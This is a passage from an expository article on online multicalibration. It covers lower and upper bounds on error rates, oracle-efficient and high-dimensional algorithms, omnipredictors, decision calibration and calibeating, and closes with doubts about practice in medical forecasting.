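The three-subset proof requires subsets that depend on the forecast. If they depend only on features and their number is fixed at $k$, a forecaster can do as well as for plain calibration, up to a constant factor. There are at most $2^k$ combinations of subsets to which a round can belong, and the forecaster knows the combination before making the forecast. The forecaster can therefore run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination. If one algorithm has an error of at most $R(n)$ after $n$ rounds, and $R$ is concave, the multicalibration error is at most

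$$2^k R(T/2^k).$$

With Dai and Fishelson's exponent, the bound is about twice the bound for plain calibration when there are three subsets, and about ten times that bound when there are ten. This method fails for the subsets in the previous proof because the forecaster would have to choose the algorithm before making its forecast, and the forecast determines which subset the round is in.

A list that grows with $T$ can restore the $T^{2/3}$ barrier. The second construction in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* again reveals the average outcome $x_t$ through the features. To simplify the proof, the outcome is now a number, either $x_t+1/4$ or $x_t-1/4$ with equal probability. The tester needs to detect forecasts that differ from $x_t$ without using the forecasts to select rounds.

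To measure how far a forecast $v$ is from the truth, one would give weight 1 to the rounds where $x_t$ is below $v$ and −1 to those where it is above. A different forecast needs a different dividing point, but multicalibration error uses the same subset for all forecast values. The proof solves this problem with Walsh patterns, a set of sequences of 1 and −1 that one can combine to form any dividing point. With four grid values and a forecast between the first and the second, the combination is:

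| Pattern | 1st value | 2nd value | 3rd value | 4th value | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −½ |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Halves | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | ½ |
| Outer and inner | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | ½ |
| **Sum** | **1** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** | |

Each pattern other than "all rounds" defines two subsets, one where it is 1 and one where it is −1. For a grid of $m$ values, the proof bounds each pattern's largest multiplier across all dividing points, and these bounds add up to at most $1+\log_2m$. If the multicalibration error on the subsets is low, the expected total distance $\sum_t|p_t-x_t|$ is therefore also low, up to a factor of order $\log m$. The full list has $2m-1$ subsets, which is 127 for a million rounds. For very long records, a random sample of the patterns gives a good enough approximation and reduces the number of subsets to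 order $\log^3T$.

Forecasts that stay close to the truth must use many different values, since the truth is spread over the grid. The proof shows that if the total distance from the truth is at most of order $T^{2/3}$, then $\sum_v\sqrt{n_v}$ must be of order $T^{2/3}$, where $n_v$ is the number of times forecast $v$ occurs. This sum would be the typical size of the chance errors if the forecaster chose forecasts without using past outcomes.

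A forecaster who does look cannot expect to reduce the error by using a forecast value whose running total is nonzero. The total is equally likely to go up or down by 1/4, so on average the error does not change. From a total of zero, either step increases the error by 1/4. The expected total error is therefore one quarter of the expected number of times the forecaster uses a value whose running total is zero.

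A random walk usually returns to zero quickly, and the expected square root of its return time, capped at $T$ rounds, is at most of order $\log T$. The forecaster therefore needs many fresh starts from zero to spread $T$ rounds over many forecast values. Adapting to past outcomes can reduce the chance errors by at most a logarithmic factor, so the multicalibration error is still at least of order $T^{2/3}/\log^2T$.

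The best rate remains open when the number of subsets grows with $T$ but more slowly than order $\log^3 T$. Running copies of a calibration algorithm seems unlikely to settle the question. The paper considers methods that mix the forecasts of several copies, each of which ignores the features. With order $\log T$ subsets, these methods need a number of copies that grows exponentially with the number of subsets, or their error can grow almost in proportion to $T$.

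### Current rates

The table gives the known rates and what they would mean for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Problem | Lower bound | Upper bound | Total error | Error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tests | Depends on the list | $T^{1/2}$ | Up to 1,000 | Up to 0.001 |
| Smooth calibration | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Plain calibration, or multicalibration on a fixed number of feature-only subsets | $T^{0.54389}$ | $T^{0.66294}$ | 1,800 to 9,500 | 0.0018 to 0.0095 |
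| Multicalibration on the three forecast-dependent subsets, or on order $\log^3T$ feature-only subsets | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Constants can matter more than the differences between some of these exponents. On the sequence with 51 true probabilities, the honest forecaster's error was 2,700 rather than 10,000. The exponents matter more when the error per round must be very small. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about a million rounds for a fixed list of tests and about a billion for multicalibration.

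### Very large classes of subsets

The basic sequential algorithm is too slow for very large classes of subsets because it works through the subsets one by one. Oracle-efficient algorithms instead use a routine, called an oracle, to search the class. Their guarantees depend on what the oracle can do.

*Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online $\ell_1$-Multicalibration* (Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla, 2025) gives an algorithm that calls a routine once per round to find the subset with the largest calibration error on past data. After $T$ rounds, its error per round is of order $T^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.03 when $T$ is one million. The best earlier oracle-efficient rate was $T^{-1/8}$, or about 0.18. The new guarantee applies if the forecaster knows in advance which features will occur, or if the features satisfy a separation condition.

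*Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an online agnostic learner, which outputs a function of the features in each round. Over time, these outputs must correlate with the forecast errors almost as well as the best single function in the class. The algorithm runs two copies of the learner for each forecast value, one to detect forecasts that are too low and one to detect those that are too high. It then needs to correct only the errors these copies detect.

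If the learner's regret after $n$ rounds is of order $\sqrt n$, the total error is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound, even though the guarantee is for the stricter swap multicalibration. The result also covers medians and other elicitable quantities, under a smoothness condition. For linear functions, gradient descent is a suitable learner, but a fast learner may not exist for more complicated classes.

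Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, give a general recipe. A no-regret learner chooses a test $h_t$ in each round. The forecaster then finds a distribution of forecasts such that, for every possible outcome $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[h_t(x_t,p)\,(y-p)\bigr]\le\varepsilon.$$

For yes-or-no outcomes, mixing two neighbouring forecasts does this, as in the algorithm based on Blackwell's theorem. For any test $h$ in the class, the definition of regret then gives

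$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_t\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)\bigr]
&\le\sum_t\mathbb{E}\bigl[h_t(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)\bigr]+\mathrm{Regret}_T\\
&\le\varepsilon T+\mathrm{Regret}_T.
\end{aligned}$$

With a suitable learner, the error is of order $\sqrt T$. This does not contradict the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound, because Farina and Perdomo measure the gap on individual tests in a chosen class. To add up the errors at every forecast value, the class must contain every pattern of signs over those values, which increases the learner's regret. The recipe also works with learners designed for delayed feedback, so a forecaster of five-year survival can make new forecasts while waiting for old outcomes.

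### Outcomes with many values

Checking every forecast value becomes much more expensive when the forecast is a list of numbers, such as the chance of rain in each of $d$ cities. A grid with spacing $1/m$ then has about $m^d$ points. Rounding to the grid causes a total error of order $T/m$. If the forecaster uses all the points equally often, chance adds an error of order

$$m^d\sqrt{T/m^d}=\sqrt{m^dT}.$$

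The two are equal when $m=T^{1/(d+2)}$, which gives a total error of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. Farina and Perdomo obtain this rate from their recipe. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 per round takes 1,000 rounds for one city, 10,000 for two and $10^{12}$ for ten.

*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) gives a forecaster that works without the grid. In each round, the forecaster computes a weighted average of the past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent. It stores this average as a possible forecast, then announces a probability distribution over all the stored averages, weighted the same way.

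This method reaches an error of $\varepsilon$ per round after $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, compared with $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ for grid methods. The same bound holds for a single event with $d$ possible outcomes, such as the next word in a text. If we take the hidden constants in the exponents to be 1, an error of 0.1 for rain in 50 states would take about $10^{17}$ rounds instead of $10^{50}$. For two cities, the grid needs fewer rounds, about 100 compared with 1,000. The new bound covers only plain calibration, with no subsets defined by features.

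## What can users of multicalibrated forecasts rely on?

A doctor who reads a forecast has to choose a treatment, and wants to know how much she can lose by taking the forecast at face value. Collina and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose that action $a$ has a payoff $u(a,y)$, between 0 and 1, when the outcome is $y$. If the event happens with frequency $q$, the average payoff is

$$u(a,q)=q\,u(a,1)+(1-q)\,u(a,0).$$

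A user who trusts the forecast $v$ chooses the action $b(v)$ with the highest $u(a,v)$. If the ECE is at most $\varepsilon$, this user's average payoff is at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of any other rule that chooses actions from the forecast alone.

To prove this, let $\bar y_v$ be the frequency of the event among cases with forecast $v$. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so replacing $v$ with $\bar y_v$ changes the average payoff of any action by at most $|\bar y_v-v|$. For every other action $a$,

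$$\begin{aligned}
u(b(v),\bar y_v)&\ge u(b(v),v)-|\bar y_v-v|\\
&\ge u(a,v)-|\bar y_v-v|\\
&\ge u(a,\bar y_v)-2\,|\bar y_v-v|.
\end{aligned}$$

Averaging over all cases turns the last term into twice the ECE.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose a user scores 1 for correctly guessing whether it will rain and 0 otherwise. The forecast is always 51%, but it rains on only 41% of days, so the ECE is 0.10. A user who trusts the forecast always guesses rain and scores 0.41 on average. Always guessing dry would score 0.59, so trusting the forecast lowers the average score by 0.18, close to the limit of 0.20.

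### Users who know something else

The bound does not cover decision rules that use information other than the forecast. In an example from Collina and colleagues, 50% of patients develop sepsis, but the rate is 80% among women and 20% among men. A forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated. A doctor gets a payoff of 1 for treating a patient who would develop sepsis or for leaving any other patient untreated. If she uses only the forecast, her average payoff is 0.5 whatever she does. She would average 0.8 by ignoring the forecast and treating only the women.

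Calibration on women and men separately solves this problem. More generally, suppose the doctor's information sorts patients into $k$ separate subsets. The proof above applies within each subset, so trusting the forecast there increases expected loss by at most twice that subset's ECE. If the size-weighted multicalibration error is at most $\varepsilon$, the total expected loss is at most $2k\varepsilon$ higher than under any rule that uses both the forecast and the subset. For women and men, this bound is $4\varepsilon$.

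If the doctor's alternative to the forecast is a rule of thumb, such as treating everyone with a high fever, two subsets are enough: the patients she would treat under that rule and the patients she would not. The subsets don't have to describe everything she knows.

The records must contain the information that defines the subsets. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who writes about calibration on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that people often expect a doctor to notice things that a model cannot, such as a patient's mood. If doctors had nothing to add, hospitals could automate the decision. She cites work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showing that forecasts calibrated on the model's information may not be enough for a better-informed user to find the best policy.

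Collina and colleagues suggest that the doctor and the model take turns giving forecasts until they roughly agree. Each new forecast $p'$ must be calibrated among the cases that share both $p'$ and the other party's previous forecast $p$. The same algebra as for the Brier score then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(p'-y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(p-p')^2].$$

Each disagreement therefore improves the forecasts. If the first forecast is calibrated, its Brier score is at most 0.25, so there can be at most 25 turns in which the mean squared disagreement is 0.01 or more. The doctor's forecasts must also meet this requirement, which is hard for a person to do.

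Two parties can agree on a forecast without having combined what they know. Suppose each sees the result of a separate fair coin flip, and the event happens if the coins land on different sides. Both forecast 50% and agree at once, although together they could predict the outcome with certainty. Collina and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that whenever a model using both parties' information could improve on a constant forecast, a model using only one party's information could too.

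### One predictor for many decisions

A forecast may also have to serve users for whom the same mistake does different amounts of harm. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, give the example of a test for an infectious disease. A mistake does much more harm if the person tested works in a nursing home than if they go for a walk. New treatments may later change the amount of harm in ways that nobody knew when the model was trained.

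Training a model for one user can discard information that another user needs, if the two users weigh mistakes differently. For example, suppose a case has two positive features and the event has probability $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. A user who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should act when $x_1-x_2$ is positive, so a model trained for that user could report only this difference. A user who considers missing an event three times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability is above 25%. The cases $(0.1,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,0.9)$ have probabilities of 17% and 36%, so the second user should act only in the second case, but can't tell them apart from the model's output because both have a difference of −0.4.

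An omnipredictor is a predictor that works for a whole family of loss functions. Write $\ell(y,a)$ for the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $k_\ell(p)$ for the action that has the lowest expected loss if $p$ is the true probability. Given a class $\mathcal{C}$ of rules $c(x)$ that choose actions directly from the features, the definition requires

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,k_\ell(p(x)))\bigr]\le\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,c(x))\bigr]+\varepsilon$$

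for every loss in the family. The comparison rule may be different for each loss, but the predictor stays the same. Users need no data to compute $k_\ell$, only their own costs.

Gopalan and his co-authors proved that a predictor multicalibrated on $\mathcal{C}$ is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that do not change too steeply with the action. A loss is convex if the loss from an average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses. The proof is short when multicalibration is exact. Among cases with forecast $v$, each rule $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$ is then uncorrelated with the outcome, so the average of $c(x)$ is the same number $\mu$ whether or not the event happens. By convexity, the average loss from always choosing $\mu$ is no greater than the average loss from following the rule. Since $v$ is the actual frequency of the event among these cases, the average loss from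 choosing $k_\ell(v)$ is no greater than that from choosing $\mu$.

The result extends to weighted sums of rules in the class. If the class contains suitable combinations of rules and groups, it also holds within each group, even if the loss differs between groups. It can fail for losses that are not convex.

### Turning losses into tests

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct argument. For outcomes $\tilde y$ simulated from the forecasts, $p(x)$ is the true probability, so no rule can beat $k_\ell(p(x))$. If each of the two strategies has about the same average loss on real outcomes as on simulated ones, then

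$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,k_\ell(p))]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde y,k_\ell(p))]\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde y,c)]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,c)].$$

The paper's criterion, loss OI, applies outcome indistinguishability to tests that compute the difference between the two strategies' losses.

To see what the two approximations require, let $\Delta_\ell(a)=\ell(1,a)-\ell(0,a)$, and assume that it lies between −1 and 1. For any way of choosing an action $a(x)$ from the features and forecast,

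$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,a(x))]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde y,a(x))]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta_\ell(a(x))\,(y-p(x))\bigr].$$

In the first approximation, the action depends only on the forecast, so the error is at most the ECE. In the second, the action is $c(x)$, which doesn't depend on the forecast, so the error is small if the predictor is multiaccurate for $\Delta_\ell(c(x))$. Neither requires conditioning on the features and the forecast together, as full multicalibration does.

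If a rule chooses between only two actions, $\Delta_\ell(c(x))$ has only two values, so multiaccuracy on the two subsets where the rule chooses each action is enough for every bounded loss, convex or not. The losses behind linear and logistic regression have the form $g(t)-yt$, up to a term that the action $t$ does not affect. For these losses, $\Delta_\ell(t)$ is $-t$, so multiaccuracy for the comparison rules themselves is enough.

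The four-cell example shows why calibration is still necessary. Suppose users guess each person's outcome, and each comparison rule uses only one feature and is therefore wrong for half of the people. The reversed forecast is multiaccurate on the single-feature subsets, but anyone who trusts it guesses wrong for 80% of people. The constant forecast is calibrated as well as multiaccurate, and guessing from it is wrong for 50%, no worse than the comparison rules. A rule based on whether A equals B would be wrong for only 20%, but the guarantee does not cover that rule unless someone adds it to the class.

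Calibration plus multiaccuracy also takes less computation to achieve than multicalibration. An algorithm can alternate between correcting calibration and correcting multiaccuracy, since both corrections reduce the squared distance from the true probabilities. If a weak learner finds functions with a correlation of at least $\sigma$, the algorithm calls the learner on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ times, compared with $1/(\alpha^2\sigma^4)$ for one multicalibration algorithm with tolerance $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ both set to 0.05, and ignoring constants, that is 400 calls instead of 64 million. These are upper bounds, so the actual difference may be smaller.

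Gopalan, Kim and Reingold showed in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* that the swap version of multicalibration is equivalent to a stronger kind of omniprediction, in which both the loss and the comparison rule may change with the forecast. For example, a hospital might send patients with high and low forecasts to different wards with different costs, and want to do as well as the best rule in each ward.

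### More than two outcomes

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that getting an omnipredictor through multicalibration takes a lot of data. Aiming directly for the weaker conditions can take much less. When outcomes are yes-or-no, comparison rules are linear, and losses are regression losses of the kind above, the best methods need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, and even a single loss requires about that many.

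The simultaneous approachability method that Hu and colleagues published in 2026 needs about $k/\varepsilon^{k+1}$ cases for $k$ possible outcomes, regardless of the number of features. An earlier bound, for finite classes of comparison rules, was about $1/\varepsilon^{4k+2}$ cases. With four outcomes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the newer bound is 400,000 cases and the earlier one is $10^{18}$.

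For two outcomes, the general bound is worse than the specialised $1/\varepsilon^2$. The specialised method relies on a small set of basic losses that approximates all proper losses for yes-or-no outcomes, but it fails for three or more outcomes. Hu and his co-authors also cite a lower bound showing that any method based on calibration and multiaccuracy needs a sample that grows exponentially with $k$.

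### One test for each action

When the decision is known in advance, far fewer tests may be enough. Suppose that a doctor can choose between three treatments, with these invented payoffs:

| Treatment | No sepsis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Antibiotics | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Surgery | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A doctor who trusts the sepsis forecasts does nothing below 20%, gives antibiotics between 20% and 60%, and operates above 60%. Decision calibration requires only that the average forecast match the frequency of sepsis within each of these three sets of patients. Collina and colleagues achieve it by running their general algorithm with one test for each action.

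Suppose that half of the patients who get antibiotics have a forecast of 30% and half have one of 50%, but sepsis actually occurs in 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. Both forecasts are off by 20 points. Over the whole set, the average forecast and the frequency of sepsis are both 40%. Antibiotics therefore have an average payoff of 0.7, exactly as the forecasts imply, compared with 0.6 for no intervention and 0.5 for surgery. The doctor could not do better by switching all these patients to either alternative.

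If the size-weighted bias on each set is at most $\varepsilon$, replacing one treatment with another throughout its set gains at most $2\varepsilon$. Replacing all three treatments gains at most $6\varepsilon$. The number of sets stays the same even when the forecast is a long list of numbers, such as a patient's expected vital signs over the next 24 hours. If payoffs are linear in those numbers, it is enough to check their averages in each set.

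This guarantee is specific to the doctor's payoffs. Another doctor might start antibiotics only when the forecast is above 40%. She would treat the patients with a forecast of 50%, of whom 30% develop sepsis, and leave untreated those with a forecast of 30%, of whom 50% develop it.

### Improving an existing forecaster

Users may already have a forecaster whose expertise they want to keep. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, changing those forecasts to 40% afterwards lowers their average squared error by $0.3^2=0.09$. But nobody knows the final frequency while the forecasts are being made. Foster and Hart showed that the frequency so far works almost as well. Each day, the new forecaster announces how often it has rained on earlier days when the old forecaster's report was the same as today's.

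They call this calibeating, because the new forecaster beats the old one's Brier score by at least the calibration part $K$, apart from a small error. If the old forecaster uses $N$ different values over $T$ days, then

$$B_{\text{new}}\le B_{\text{old}}-K_{\text{old}}+\frac{N(\ln T+1)}{T}.$$

The proof compares running averages with final ones. Let $y_1,\dots,y_n$ be the outcomes on the days with one particular report, and let $\bar y_i$ be the average of the first $i$. Then

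$$\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\bar y_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl(1-\frac1i\Bigr)(y_i-\bar y_{i-1})^2.$$

Using the running averages therefore adds at most $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\le\ln n+1$ to the total squared error for each report. With 11 possible reports and 10,000 days, this adds at most about 0.011 to the average squared error per day.

In the alternating weather, the forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days has a Brier score of 0.0625. A calibeating forecaster who says 50% the first time each report appears is right every day from the third on, and scores 0.005 over the first 100 days.

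The new forecasts may themselves be miscalibrated. To prevent this, Foster and Hart run a randomised calibration algorithm separately for each report of the old forecaster. The new forecasts are then multicalibrated on the subsets defined by the old forecaster's reports.

The same method can improve on several forecasters by treating every combination of their reports as a subset. But three forecasters with 11 possible reports each have 1,331 combinations, and after 10,000 days the error term in the bound is still above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Collina and colleagues instead use one test per forecaster, weighted by the difference between that forecaster's report and the new forecast. Passing these tests ensures a Brier score almost as low as the best forecaster's, but does not guarantee the further improvement by $K$.

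Okoroafor, Sun and Kleinberg (2024), in *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, cover other proper scoring rules as well. They extend the payoff vector for calibration with one coordinate that measures how much worse the new forecaster scores than the old one. Reporting the true probability would keep every coordinate small in expectation, so Blackwell's theorem applies. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the calibration error and the loss of accuracy are both about 0.01 after a million rounds. Accepting a calibration error of 0.06 would reduce the loss of accuracy to 0.004.

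### Doubts about practice

These guarantees concern averages, but a doctor may have to defend a decision about a single patient in court. Hullman points out that the doctor might need to show that nobody could have decided better with the information available. A good calibration record does not show this, because another predictor could pass the same tests and give that patient a very different forecast.

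The guarantees also apply only to the population that supplied the data. Hullman suspects that hospitals usually check calibration before they start using a model and only sporadically afterwards. Multicalibration protects against some changes in the population. In the sepsis example, if the share of women rises from 50% to 80%, the overall rate rises to 68% and the constant forecast of 50% is wrong. Forecasts of 80% for women and 20% for men remain calibrated, but only if the rates within each sex stay the same. Treatment may change those rates, but the basic bound assumes that actions do not affect outcomes.

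In a second post, Hullman asks whether multicalibration is realistic when there are very many possible diagnoses or features. She mentions medical researchers who consider calibration for every combination of features utopian and think ordinary calibration is enough. Their objection is convincing if forecasts must be calibrated for every combination, but much weaker if they must be calibrated only for a short list of large subsets. However, a short list protects only the users whose information or alternative rules it covers.

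She also notes that there are far fewer empirical results than theorems. In one comparison by Hansen and colleagues, post-processing reduced the worst calibration error on any group from 0.287 to 0.104 for naive Bayes, a simple classifier, and raised its accuracy from 71% to 84%. Isotonic regression, which corrects only overall calibration, achieved 0.122 and 83%. Neural networks and random forests did not benefit. Tax and colleagues' results from Meta mostly measure the quality of forecasts, not of the decisions people make with them.

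A reader of Hullman's first post argued that the only way to show whether a model helps is a trial that randomly assigns decision-makers to work with or without it. The reader cited one such trial, of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department. The system cut the median time to antibiotics from 3 hours to 2.3 and reduced mortality very slightly.
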